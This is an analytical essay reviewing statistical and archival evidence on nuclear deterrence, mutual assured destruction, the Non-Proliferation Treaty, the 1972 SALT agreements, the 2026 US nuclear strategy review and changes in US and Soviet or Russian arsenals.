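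The assumption of a constant risk is also doubtful, since 1962 was surely more dangerous than 1995. If the risk was 25 percent in each of three years and zero in all the others, the chance of this record would be 42 percent, almost the same as with a steady 1 percent a year. Steward made a similar calculation for three crises: Cuba in 1962, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the Kargil War between India and Pakistan in 1999. If each had a 10 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war, the chance that none would do so was about 70 percent. If each had a 20 percent chance, it was 51 percent. At the conventional 5 percent threshold, three crises without nuclear war rule out only a risk above 63 percent per crisis. The choice of crises is also debatable, because Israel's opponents in 1973, Egypt and Syria, had no nuclear weapons.

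The record contains even less information about mutual assured destruction, which existed for only part of the 81 years. Intriligator and Brito's model puts the superpowers inside the cone of mutual deterrence only from about 1974. Counting from then gives 52 years and an upper limit of 5.8 percent on the yearly chance of nuclear war. If two hostile superpowers without a secure deterrent would have had a 10 percent yearly chance, it is fair to say that something held the risk down. The count cannot show whether that was fear of retaliation, treaties or satisfaction with the borders of Europe.

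The effect of treaties is even harder to detect, because their claimed effect is smaller. Suppose the risk of nuclear war without them would have been 1 percent a year for 50 years, and that they halved it. The expected number of nuclear wars over that period would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, and the chance of having none would rise from 61 to 78 percent. Halving the risk would be a major achievement, but about 600 years without nuclear war would have to pass before the record favoured the lower risk by twenty to one.

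*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) tests a simple random model, first proposed by Lewis Fry Richardson, against the wars between states from 1823 to 2003. In the model, new wars begin at a constant average rate. Their sizes follow a power law, in which the chance of a war with *x* battle deaths is proportional to *x* raised to a negative power, so most wars are small and a few are very large. Both the timing and the sizes of the real wars were statistically indistinguishable from the model's, and the data after 1945 give no clear sign that nuclear weapons changed how often states go to war. But the largest wars are so rare in such a model that several decades without one are unremarkable, and the test could easily miss a real change in their frequency.

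### Do two nuclear states fight each other less?

Political scientists get more observations by treating each pair of states in each year as one observation, a "pair-year", and recording whether the two states fought. Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, used such a dataset to test whether nuclear weapons prevent war. The study used a generalized estimating equation, a form of regression that accounts for repeated observations of the same pair, and controlled for other influences on war. It found that disputes and war were more likely when only one state in a pair had nuclear weapons, and that the odds of war were lower when both did. According to Steward, the 95 percent confidence interval implied that pairs without nuclear weapons were between 893,000 and 8,531,000 times more likely to go to war than pairs in which both states had them.

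The raw counts cannot support a number of that size. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath 2020) reports that Rauchhaus's data contain 62 wars in about 454,800 pair-years in which at most one state had nuclear weapons, and none in the 805 pair-years in which both did. At the average rate for the first group, 805 pair-years would produce 0.11 wars, so the chance of seeing none is about 90 percent even if nuclear weapons have no effect.

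The estimates in the millions come from a statistical problem called separation. This type of regression estimates how much nuclear weapons change the odds of war. When the nuclear group has no wars, the best-fitting answer is that the weapons cut the odds to zero, which is minus infinity on the logarithmic scale the software uses. The software stops at some large finite number, which can be mistaken for a finding. In *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, Bell and Miller (2015) give the central estimate as a 2.7 million-fold reduction. Applied to the average rate for other pairs, that would mean one war in about 20 billion pair-years, and 805 pair-years are far too few to establish such a low rate.

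Bell and Miller reran the analysis with Firth's method, a correction that keeps such estimates finite, and found that two nuclear states are not significantly less likely to fight a war than other pairs. The estimate depends on whether the Kargil War counts as a war, since it was within about 100 battlefield deaths of the usual threshold, according to Steward. If it does not count, pairs without nuclear weapons are 1.6 times as likely to fight as nuclear pairs, with a 95 percent interval from 0.09 to 30. If it counts, they are about half as likely, with an interval from 0.08 to 3. These intervals are compatible with a strong deterrent effect, with no effect, and with nuclear weapons making war several times more likely, so the data cannot show which is true.

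Firth's method depends on an assumption of its own. Beiser-McGrath showed that in the simplest case it amounts to adding half an observation to each cell of the table, including half a war between nuclear states, when the average rate would predict only 0.11. The correction therefore makes nuclear pairs look about four and a half times as war-prone as others, although they fought no wars in the data. (Beiser-McGrath, working from rounded rates, gives six times.) Starting instead from a Cauchy distribution centred on no effect makes nuclear pairs look less war-prone, as in the data, but adds no information. When Beiser-McGrath applied this distribution to economic sanctions and war, which also never occurred together in the data, the result closely resembled the starting distribution.

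Using Bell and Miller's data, Rainey (2016), in *Dealing with Separation in Logistic Regression Models*, concluded that the assumption built into Firth's method often produces smaller effects and narrower intervals than even a very sceptical researcher would choose. Both the estimate in the millions and the estimate near zero therefore depend heavily on the statistical method used.

More careful arithmetic would not settle which pairs to compare. Most of the 454,800 pair-years involve states like Bolivia and Nepal, which have no reason to fight and no means of reaching each other. The nuclear states are mostly strong, with interests far from home, and several are bitter rivals. Without nuclear weapons they would presumably have fought more often than the average pair, so the true expected number of wars is above 0.11. The observed zero would be surprising by the 5 percent convention only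 if the expected number were about 3, which requires a rate 27 times the average. People who credit deterrence think the United States and the Soviet Union were that likely to fight without nuclear weapons. Bell and Miller (2013) answer that nuclear states have other reasons for peace, including the cost of any war between great powers and the distance between most of them. The regressions control for some of this, but the conclusion depends mainly on a judgement about what the superpowers would have done without the bomb.

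Lesser conflicts are common enough to support firmer conclusions. Beardsley and Asal (2009), in *Nuclear Weapons as Shields*, studied all international crises from 1945 to 2000. After correcting for two forms of selection bias, they found that opponents of nuclear states held back from violence, although crises were about as common as before. Steward found a similar pattern in a simpler comparison of Cold War disputes. After a state acquired nuclear weapons, its disputes grew into wars a third as often as before. That comparison is weaker evidence, because much else changed for the same states after 1945.

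Researchers disagree about whether nuclear weapons also make their owners more aggressive. Bell and Miller found that pairs with one nuclear state had more low-level conflict but no more war. They thought this was most likely because new nuclear states widen their interests and quarrel with countries they had never fought before. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and attributed the increase in low-level conflict to their decisions to include every pair of states, however remote from each other, and to pool the pairs as though they differed only in the variables measured. With other ways of handling differences between pairs, the aggressive effect was not robust, but nuclear states were less likely to be the target of a military dispute.

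The finding that opponents of nuclear states hold back is the best statistical support for deterrence. It does not test MAD, however, because many of those opponents had no nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed the other side in return. Deterrence is also incomplete, since Egypt, Syria, Iraq and Argentina all attacked nuclear states or their territories.

These studies also measure war, but the expected loss from war depends on how destructive wars are as well as how often they occur. If nuclear weapons made wars between great powers a tenth as frequent but twenty times as destructive, the expected loss would double. Steward raises this possibility and notes that the data are not enough to settle it, because nobody knows how much rarer these wars have become.

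### Does a stable balance bring more small conflicts?

The studies described so far record only whether a state has nuclear weapons, but MAD depends on whether each side can retaliate. Trager and Matthew Kroenig compared nuclear states with one another to test their model of the stability-instability paradox. Their dataset covers 624 pair-years from 1950 to 1992 in which both states had nuclear weapons. They counted a pair as stable if each state could deliver the weapons to the other's homeland by missile or bomber. The outcome they measured was a "militarized dispute", which ranges from threats and shows of force to war, and the dataset contains 46 of these.

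Stable pairs had a dispute in 10 percent of years and unstable pairs in 4 percent. If stability did not affect disputes, a gap this large would occur by chance about 4 times in 1,000. Kroenig and Trager then controlled for distance, military strength, democracy and trade, and estimated that moving from an unstable to a stable balance raised the yearly chance of a dispute from 0.05 to 0.5 percent, an increase of 952 percent. Both estimates are very uncertain. The interval runs from almost zero to 0.4 percent for unstable pairs and from almost zero to 3.4 percent for stable pairs, so nearly all of the first lies inside the second. The raw difference, a factor of about two and a half, is a safer guide to the size of the effect.

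The disputes may also cause the stability, since two states that quarrel often have more reason to build missiles that can reach each other. Kroenig and Trager checked for this in two ways. They estimated each pair's likelihood of becoming stable from the general power of the two states and added it to the regression, which still gave a rise of roughly 400 percent. They also dropped the main nuclear rivals, the United States with the Soviet Union and India with Pakistan, and the result held. These checks help, but the first does not capture hostility, which is the factor most likely to drive both the missiles and the disputes.

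The measure of stability is a bigger problem. A pair counts as stable if each side's missiles or bombers have the range to reach the other, even if a surprise attack would destroy them all on the ground. Wohlstetter's objection to counting striking forces applies here too. A second measure also counts a pair as unstable if one side has at least three-quarters of the pair's warheads. A third scores pairs as more stable the more weapons both have, which builds in the assumption that large arsenals are safer. All three measures gave effects in the same direction. But the pairs they rate as stable may be well-armed powers with worldwide interests, which would clash more often whatever their chances of surviving a first strike. There are also few separate cases, since the nuclear states of the period form at most a few dozen pairs and each pair changes little from year to year.

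Bell and Miller found little evidence for the paradox when they compared nuclear pairs with all others and controlled for how much each pair had fought before both sides had the bomb. In *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, Atwell and Logan (2026) attribute the mixed results to earlier datasets, which recorded direct clashes but overlooked indirect conflict, in which rivals fight through others. When they included indirect conflict, they found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. This fits the Cold War, in which the superpowers armed opposite sides in many local wars but never fought each other openly. Nuclear weapons may not be the cause, however, since any two global rivals might compete through clients.

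### Does the Non-Proliferation Treaty keep states from seeking the bomb?

Researchers can compare members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) with non-members because nearly every state has had to decide whether to join, and states joined at different times. Bressler's review of this research, *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, reproduces a count of 13 quantitative studies. In six, members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

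The count comes from Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, whose 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* tried to improve on those studies. A treaty's effect is difficult to measure because governments choose whether to join. In a hypothetical group of 100 states, 20 are tempted by nuclear weapons, and each of these has a 10 percent chance of pursuing them in any year, whether or not it joins the treaty. The other 80 have no interest. If 10 of the tempted states and 75 of the others join, members pursue weapons in 1.2 percent of years and non-members in 6.7 percent. The treaty looks very effective, even though it has no effect in this example.

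Fuhrmann and Lupu dealt with this by estimating how likely each country was to ratify in each year. They then matched members' country-years with non-members' country-years that were similar on that estimate and on other variables. In the example, matching would compare tempted members with tempted non-members, and the false effect would disappear. In the real data, a large gap remained. The estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 1.14 percent for members and 6.65 percent for non-members, and members were also less likely to acquire them.

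Matching works only if the recorded variables reveal which governments are tempted to build the bomb, and those governments have good reason to hide it. A sceptic would have to claim that a hidden factor of this kind explains the finding. Fuhrmann and Lupu tested this possibility and found that a hidden factor would have to be quite strong to reverse their result, which is the best statistical evidence that the Non-Proliferation Treaty works. Hidden factors could also make the treaty look less effective than it is, for example if allies press the states they most suspect into joining.

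Bressler, writing for CSIS, doubts that statistics can settle whether the treaty restrains its members. The ideal test would compare history with a second history in which the treaty never existed, and the next best would assign membership at random. Without either, three types of member look the same in the data. Some never wanted the bomb. Some wanted it but joined under pressure, and inspections and the threat of sanctions then stood in their way. Others joined under one government, and a later one regretted it but could not leave without revealing its plans. The treaty restrained only the last two types. Bressler calls the question "fundamentally unidentified", a term from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke. Weapons programmes are also secret and few, so changing the start dates of a handful can alter the results.

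Other research confirms this selection. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter, 2010) describes a study by Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar of which states joined the treaty between 1968 and 2000, and when. States tended to join early if they were in safe neighbourhoods or would have found a bomb technically or economically difficult to build, while states with more to give up joined late. Etel Solingen studied nine countries and found that most decisions to stay non-nuclear came before ratification, including those of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea, however, pursued weapons after joining. Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities began to fall after 1960, eight years before the treaty opened for signature. They credit a change in norms, which they link to a United Nations resolution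 of 1961, and think the treaty then strengthened those norms.

The treaty may do more to stop states from finishing weapons programmes than from starting them. Philipp Bleek found that joining had no effect on whether states began programmes, but that members which had begun were less likely to finish. This fits how the treaty works, since inspectors cannot change what a government wants but can make a secret programme slower and riskier. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and that the spread of civilian nuclear technology, which the treaty encourages, offset the restraint. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, also from CSIS, observes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has withdrawn.

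Taken together, the evidence makes it more likely that the treaty had a moderate effect than none. Kaplow built statistical models of proliferation for one period at a time, tested how well each predicted the other periods, and found that the causes of proliferation had changed over time. An estimate from the Cold War may therefore be a poor guide to what governments would do today if the treaty weakened.

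### From the spread of weapons to their use

All of these treaty studies measure whether states seek or acquire nuclear weapons, not whether they use them. To conclude from them that the treaty has made nuclear war less likely, one must also assume that more nuclear states would make it more likely.

The simplest argument for that premise is arithmetic. Nine nuclear states form 36 pairs, and twenty would form 190. If each arsenal had a 0.1 percent risk of accidental or unauthorised launch each year, the combined risk would be about 0.9 percent for nine arsenals and about 2 percent for twenty. But most of the new pairs would have no quarrel, and nobody has measured the risk per arsenal, because no such launch against another country has happened. Waltz, and Intriligator and Brito, reject the premise for deliberate attack because they expect each new nuclear state to be careful and hard to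 attack. Suh's finding that nuclear states are targeted less often gives them some support.

The premise that the spread of nuclear weapons raises the risk of their use is stronger for accidents than for deliberate war, because every new arsenal adds its own chance of a mistake. If the treaty has moderately slowed that spread, it is reasonable to believe that it has also lowered the risk of nuclear use, although no study has estimated by how much.

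Researchers cannot compare the United States and the Soviet Union with a similar pair of states that declined to sign treaties capping their weapons, because there was no other pair of superpowers. The two governments also usually signed these treaties when relations were improving anyway. Evidence about the treaties has to come from what the two governments wrote and said at the time, and from the weapons they built with and without limits.

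## What archives show about leaders, deterrence and negotiation

By the early 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other after absorbing a first strike. Waltz thought that sensible governments in that position would see no point in competing further. Historians can check whether American leaders agreed by using minutes and memoranda from several administrations, and recordings that Kennedy, Johnson and Nixon made of their own conversations. They have far fewer Soviet records, so the evidence is mostly about Washington.

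### Did leaders think superiority was pointless?

Jervis made the fullest case for nuclear revolution theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that because nobody can win an all-out nuclear war, a lead in weapons is little use in bargaining. He expected few crises between the superpowers, and thought local actors in peripheral areas would start most of them. Perkovich, in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack* (2021), stresses that the theory is a claim that competition should fade, not a prediction that it will.

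In *The Revolution That Failed*, Green (2020) traced American decisions from 1969 to 1979 through some 20,000 pages of documents. Civilian leaders under Nixon, Ford and Carter repeatedly backed weapons that could destroy Soviet forces. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, argued that the ability to destroy hardened silos would make American threats more credible. A 1972 analysis for the National Security Council found that improvements to the Minuteman missile could leave the Soviet Union with only 35 intercontinental missiles after an American attack. Green found little evidence that officers had pushed reluctant civilians into the arms race, which many scholars had blamed on the armed forces and their suppliers.

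Green's explanation is that leaders thought new technology might undo MAD, so each side had to keep investing to stay safe. Even a government that could never disarm its rival might also gain by making the rival doubt its own ability to retaliate, because the rival would then spend money on protecting its forces and might act more carefully.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press reach a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020). They argue that a secure arsenal is hard to build and can become insecure as a rival's technology improves. In a 2017 article they calculated that the chance of a single American submarine-launched warhead destroying a hardened silo had risen from 9 percent in 1985 to 80 percent. Submarine missiles were once useful mainly against cities and other soft targets, but they are now accurate enough to threaten silos too.

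### What tracking submarines does to a second strike

If silos are vulnerable, a second strike depends on keeping other weapons hidden. Long and Green (2015) argue in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that the United States became much better at finding hidden weapons than most analysts believed.

A submarine's machinery and propeller give off low-frequency sound that can travel hundreds of miles in deep water. The US Navy laid listening arrays on the seabed, a network known as SOSUS, and later towed others behind ships. Analysts could estimate a submarine's position by comparing what several arrays picked up, and aircraft or an attack submarine could then follow it. American intelligence also used intercepted signals and satellites to search for mobile missiles on land. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, praises this research but notes how often the argument relies on words such as "likely"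 and "could have". Much of the evidence concerns the ability to locate submarines, but an attacker would also have to sink them all almost simultaneously.

A disarming strike would have to sink every Soviet missile submarine before it could fire. Suppose that ten are at sea with 16 warheads each, and that the US Navy has a 90 percent chance of sinking each one in time. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of sinking all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35 percent, so at least 16 warheads survive in roughly two cases out of three. Even at 99 percent per submarine, there is almost a one in ten chance that at least one gets away. The outcomes might not be independent, since one noisy pump design could make a whole class of submarines easier to detect. An American president could therefore never count on a disarming strike, but Soviet planners could not be certain of retaliating from the sea either,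 and Green's argument requires only that Soviet uncertainty.

Charles Glaser, one of the scholars whose theory Green attacks, accepts part of this. In his review of Green's book in Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues' *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), he concedes that Soviet submarines were more vulnerable than the public literature of the time indicated. But they were most vulnerable while Soviet silos were still hard to destroy, so the Soviet Union appears to have kept its ability to retaliate throughout. It later built quieter submarines, changed how it operated them, and deployed mobile missiles as its silos became easier to hit. Green also finds that MAD lasted through the Cold War.

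Moscow may still have felt insecure. *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security 1970 to 1985* (Perse, 1986), a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, collects statements by American defence officials, who often said that the Soviet Union expected Western forces to attack its missile submarines. Such attacks in a conventional war might push a government towards using its missiles before it lost them. Brooks, a former submarine commander and ambassador, disagreed. He argued that the Soviet navy would lose submarines one at a time over days or weeks, and that no single loss would justify starting a nuclear war.

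Missile submarines look fairly safe for now. Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. Only AI processing of passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, offered a real improvement in detection, and the gain was incremental. None threatened submarines that are currently hard to find. Stefanick (2025) thinks new technology is more likely to protect missile submarines than to threaten them over long periods, because of the geography and oceanography involved in tracking them.

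### Caution in crises

Defenders of Jervis reply that leaders stayed cautious in crises, whatever weapons they bought. On the first day of the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the United States had many times more deliverable warheads than the Soviet Union, Kennedy told his advisers that the Soviets already had enough to "blow us up". Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, conclude that Kennedy saw no value in superiority when the danger was greatest. Advocates of superiority answer that Khrushchev, who had the smaller arsenal, withdrew his missiles from Cuba. The crisis fits both readings, because the United States also had far stronger conventional forces around Cuba, which could explain the withdrawal.

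A more direct test came in October 1969, when Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert around the world to frighten Moscow into pressing North Vietnam for concessions. Perkovich, drawing on a book by William Burr and Jeffrey Kimball, writes that the alert had no effect on Soviet leaders. Nixon thought he would have to appear mad for the threat to work, which is roughly what Jervis's theory implies about nuclear threats between states that can destroy each other. Perkovich adds that the nuclear balance had almost no effect on the Vietnam talks, the 1973 Middle East war, or the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Green mentions none of these cases.

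The written record has the same gap. Fiona Cunningham, another reviewer in the Talmadge and colleagues collection, points out that American leaders did not explain how a better arsenal would make the Soviet Union back down if the Soviets could still destroy several American cities. Glaser adds that officials under Nixon and Ford rarely estimated how many Soviet weapons would survive an American strike, or how Moscow might respond to a new missile during the ten years it took to deploy. Officials methodically trying to escape MAD would have needed both estimates. The Nixon and Ford officials seem to have wanted counterforce weapons largely because the United States was good at making them.

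The leaders accepted that they could not fight a nuclear war, but did not conclude that they should stop preparing for one. Their acceptance is good evidence that fear of retaliation restrained them, but it does not show that the restraint required full MAD. American presidents were also cautious in the early 1950s, when the Soviet Union could do far less damage in return.

China drew different conclusions from the superpowers about nuclear weapons. For decades it kept a small force intended only for retaliation and did not try to match theirs. Cunningham suggests that a book on Chinese strategy could be called "The Revolution that Succeeded". China's recent build-up makes that title less apt, although a government that fears American counterforce could also build more weapons to preserve its ability to retaliate.

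### The bargain of 1972

If leaders did not think MAD had ended the competition, they may have wanted something other than stability from treaties. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Interim Agreement on offensive missiles in May 1972. Two historians have used American archives to reconstruct what the Nixon administration wanted from these agreements.

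According to James Cameron's *The Double Game* (2018), Kennedy and Johnson privately doubted that nuclear superiority was worth much, but defended it in public because they feared Congress and the voters. In June 1967 Johnson and McNamara urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to limit missile defences, and Kosygin objected to restricting weapons that protect people. Three months later, under political pressure at home, the Johnson administration announced a thin missile defence of its own.

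Nixon, by contrast, disliked MAD and wanted superiority, but Congress was increasingly unwilling to pay for it. In August 1969 his missile defence programme, Safeguard, survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tied vote. The United States had stopped expanding its land-based missile force at 1,054, while the Soviet Union was adding about 200 missiles a year. Cameron concludes that Nixon accepted parity and limits on defences because he could not get the money for anything else.

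The SALT talks opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The following spring, the United States, which had already tested MIRVs, proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspections that Moscow was sure to refuse. The ban would have stopped Soviet work before the first test. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, without inspections, which would have let it catch up while American missiles stayed in storage. Neither government pursued the matter, and the United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles in June 1970.

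Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that a ban on MIRVs would have required leaders in both capitals to overrule their armed forces and risk losing military support for the talks. Kissinger reportedly decided early to seek limits on defences but not on MIRVs because the Pentagon strongly opposed a ban. Yet Smith also recalled Kissinger saying that he favoured a ban if the United States could verify it. Glaser uses this evidence against Green's view that the military had little influence on arms control. The Senate had to approve treaties, and the administration believed it needed the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to win the vote.

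Limits on missile defences were easier to agree. The United States suggested that each side defend only its capital, and the Soviet Union accepted. American negotiators then backed away from the proposal because Congress did not want to pay for defending Washington and work on the Safeguard system was under way at a missile field in North Dakota. The two governments eventually agreed to allow each side two sites, one for the capital and one for a missile field, with 100 interceptors at each.

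Agreement on offensive weapons took longer. Soviet negotiators wanted to count American aircraft based in Europe that could reach Soviet territory, and in December 1970 they proposed a treaty on defences alone. Nixon and Kissinger refused, because Safeguard was their main bargaining chip against the Soviet build-up. Kissinger then negotiated privately with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, without Smith's knowledge. In May 1971 the two governments announced that they would limit defences by treaty and also agree on "certain measures" to limit offensive weapons. The aircraft were left out, but Kissinger had not made clear whether submarine missiles were included. On a secret visit to Moscow in April 1972 he got them included by accepting a high limit on the Soviet total.

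| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up | Nationwide missile defence; equal numbers of launchers for five years | Nationwide missile defence; new silos beyond those under construction; its demand to count American aircraft in Europe |
| Kept | MIRVs, heavy bombers, aircraft in Europe, freedom to improve accuracy | A lead in launchers: about 1,618 land-based to 1,054, and up to 950 on submarines to 710; its largest missiles; freedom to develop MIRVs |

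John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), argues that the Nixon administration used arms limits to steer the competition. Kissinger and the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted to cap the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, and leave open the areas in which American industry was better. In return for supporting the agreements, Laird and the Joint Chiefs demanded faster work on the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. Green similarly argues that an agreed ceiling on numbers suited Washington because the Soviet state could extract enormous resources for weapons, whereas American presidents had better technology but a reluctant Congress. James Schlesinger, a later defence secretary, told the British defence minister that cruise missiles were attractive partly because they made verification harder.

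Cameron's and Maurer's accounts complement each other. Pressure from Congress explains why Nixon needed some limit on Soviet numbers, and the wish to compete explains which limits he sought. But memoranda are imperfect evidence of motive. An official who had to win over the Joint Chiefs had good reason to present any agreement as a way of beating the Soviet Union, even if he also wanted a safer balance, as Smith and other officials clearly did.

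### Would they have done it anyway?

In the 1990s a group of scholars found that states nearly always comply with international agreements, although hardly anyone punishes violations. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that this record may only reflect a selection effect, because governments choose what they sign and may choose easy treaties. They illustrated this with a school board member who attends orchestra concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and in a rival district that has made no cuts. The orchestras in both make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that the cuts did no harm, but her district's orchestras may have switched to easier music.

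On this argument, the important feature of a treaty is its "depth", or how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done. States gain more by cheating on deeper treaties, so those treaties need harsher punishment. In a worked example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent. If they agree to cut them by 5 percent, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to stop both from cheating. A cut of more than about 37 percent would not hold even if the retaliation lasted forever.

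The Interim Agreement looks shallow by this measure, as Downs and colleagues concluded. The United States had no land-based launchers under construction when it accepted the freeze, and the Soviet Union could finish those it was building. Both could add submarine missiles and improve the weapons they had. The freeze may have constrained Moscow more, since it had been building quickly, but nobody knows how many more silos it would have dug. Maurer's evidence strengthens the case that the agreement was shallow for the United States, because Nixon's officials chose limits that would not interfere with their plans.

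The effect of the ABM Treaty is harder to judge. Congress had nearly killed Safeguard in 1969, so the United States would probably not have built a large system in the 1970s anyway, and the Soviet Union had deployed only a modest defence around Moscow. The treaty therefore required little of either country when they signed it. It required more of the United States once Reagan wanted defences that it prohibited. In 1986 Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish their nuclear weapons, but the summit failed because Reagan would not accept limits on his missile defence programme. A later president had to leave the treaty to build a national missile defence. The treaty may therefore have restrained the United States more in its second decade than in its first, although either party could withdraw on six months' notice, which limits how much restraint to credit to it.

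Downs and colleagues also looked at more demanding treaties. They describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Japan broke its rules systematically, and the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons when the limit was 33,000. The 1987 treaty eliminated medium-range missiles, and the 1991 treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40 percent. Both were large changes from the build-up before them. But the Soviet political system was collapsing, so earlier Soviet behaviour is a poor guide to what Moscow would have done without the treaties.

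The selection argument is therefore strong against the claim that the 1972 agreements held down the number of weapons, but weaker against claims of other benefits. Each side can still learn the other's plans from an agreement that only records what both already intend, and a government that expects its rival to build fewer silos has less reason to prepare for the worst. Whether that happened depends on what the two sides built afterwards.

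### The American guidance of 2026

What leaders believe about MAD is again uncertain. On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, and Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, previewed a review of American nuclear strategy at a conference in Omaha. The draft strategy is classified, but according to an NBC News report excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News* (2026), it emphasises the possible use of shorter-range tactical weapons in a regional war with China or Russia.

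The review also reportedly gives less weight to damage limitation, the ability to destroy, intercept or disable enemy weapons before they land. That would bring Washington closer to Jervis's view. The United States has traditionally refused to acknowledge that it and China are vulnerable to each other, but Colby said in Omaha that neither could "absolutely dominate" because both had nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

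Colby set out the reasoning in an official speech to the National War College in May, *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy* (Colby, 2026). He says American strategy cannot assume that the United States will care more about a conflict than its opponent does. An opponent fighting near its own territory may see its security and political survival at stake. This is Powell's argument about resolve. If the stakes for the United States are important but not existential, a threat of all-out nuclear war is hard to believe, and Colby expects a president would refuse to carry it out. Supporters of the review conclude that the president needs smaller options in proportion to the stakes. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colby told the Omaha audience he worried more about a regional war in which someone used a few nuclear weapons than about a mass attack on the United States. Correll said the aim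 was to make any adversary more reluctant to use nuclear weapons in a regional war.

Advocates of superiority object that a limited threat works only if the United States could also win at the next level of escalation, because otherwise the opponent can answer a small strike with a larger one. The Arms Control Association (2026) criticises the review for a different reason. It accepts that less damage limitation could remove a reason for a strategic arms race with Russia and China, but warns that the Pentagon is accepting a greater risk of uncontrolled escalation in return for cheaper deterrence. Colby and Correll said that the policy on when the United States would use nuclear weapons, which allows first use in an emergency, had not changed. In 2022, before he took office, Colby had recommended limited nuclear strikes in a war with China.

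American officials made similar arguments in the 1970s. Kissinger thought limited options would give the Soviets "excuses not to escalate", and Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, hoped to keep a nuclear war under political control. Cunningham found that officials never settled whether limited strikes were meant to frighten the enemy with the risk of a larger war or to fight a small one. Colby himself has named the main danger, which is that one side might mistake a military move for preparation for a total attack and respond on a far larger scale, according to Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war*.

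Guidance is also better evidence of what officials think than of what their government would do. Perkovich cites political scientist Scott Sagan's finding that American nuclear command staff did not follow the guidance they received in the 1970s and later. Klippenstein (2026) reports in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* that Colby told the Senate in September 2026 that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options. By law, the Pentagon must report to Congress before it puts new guidance into effect.

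Colby still sees a place for arms control. In Omaha he called talks with China realistic but said arms control must go beyond treaties and take account of China's rise, according to Defense Daily's *Colby: Arms Control Must Evolve Beyond Treaties*. Congress has paid to reopen missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and ordered plans to add warheads to Minuteman missiles. The administration has asked for $17.5 billion for Golden Dome, its national missile defence. These programmes would increase American capacity for damage limitation, whatever the review concludes about it.

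## Arsenals with and without treaty limits

Advocates of treaties expect to see reopened missile tubes and extra warheads once limits lapse. Washington and Moscow exchanged figures on their strategic forces for decades, so it is easier to use the arsenals than memoranda to judge whether the limits had been holding those weapons back.

| Date | US warheads | US delivery vehicles | Soviet or Russian warheads | Soviet or Russian delivery vehicles |
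|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000–5,000 | about 2,200 | about 2,000 | about 1,800 |
| 1979 | about 10,000 | 2,283 | 5,000–6,500 | 2,504 |
| September 1990 | 10,563 | 2,246 | 10,271 | 2,500 |
| December 2001 | 5,949 | 1,237 | 5,518 | 1,136 |
| July 2009 | 5,916 | 1,188 | 3,897 | 809 |
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 882 | 1,537 | 521 |
| 2022–23 | 1,419 | 662 | 1,549 | 540 |

The warhead figures for 1970 and 1979 are rough estimates. Air & Space Forces Magazine published the 2011 figures. The last row combines American data from March 2023 with Russian data from September 2022, the last that Moscow supplied. It draws on two surveys by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* and *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*.

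Most of the fall in the American warhead count between 2009 and 2011 came from a change in counting rules. START I assigned each type of missile a fixed number of warheads, regardless of how many it carried. New START counted the warheads on each missile but counted each bomber as one warhead. A bomber can carry 16 to 20, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

### More warheads on the same missiles

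The interim agreement of 1972 capped launchers. The United States kept 1,054 silo missiles and 656 submarine missiles through the decade, but its warheads roughly doubled. It put three warheads on each of 550 Minuteman missiles, which added 1,100. It also replaced the missiles on 31 submarines, each with 16 tubes. The old missile could hit only a single target, while the new one carried about ten warheads, which added roughly 4,500. The Soviet Union began the same conversion in the mid-1970s and caught up by 1990.

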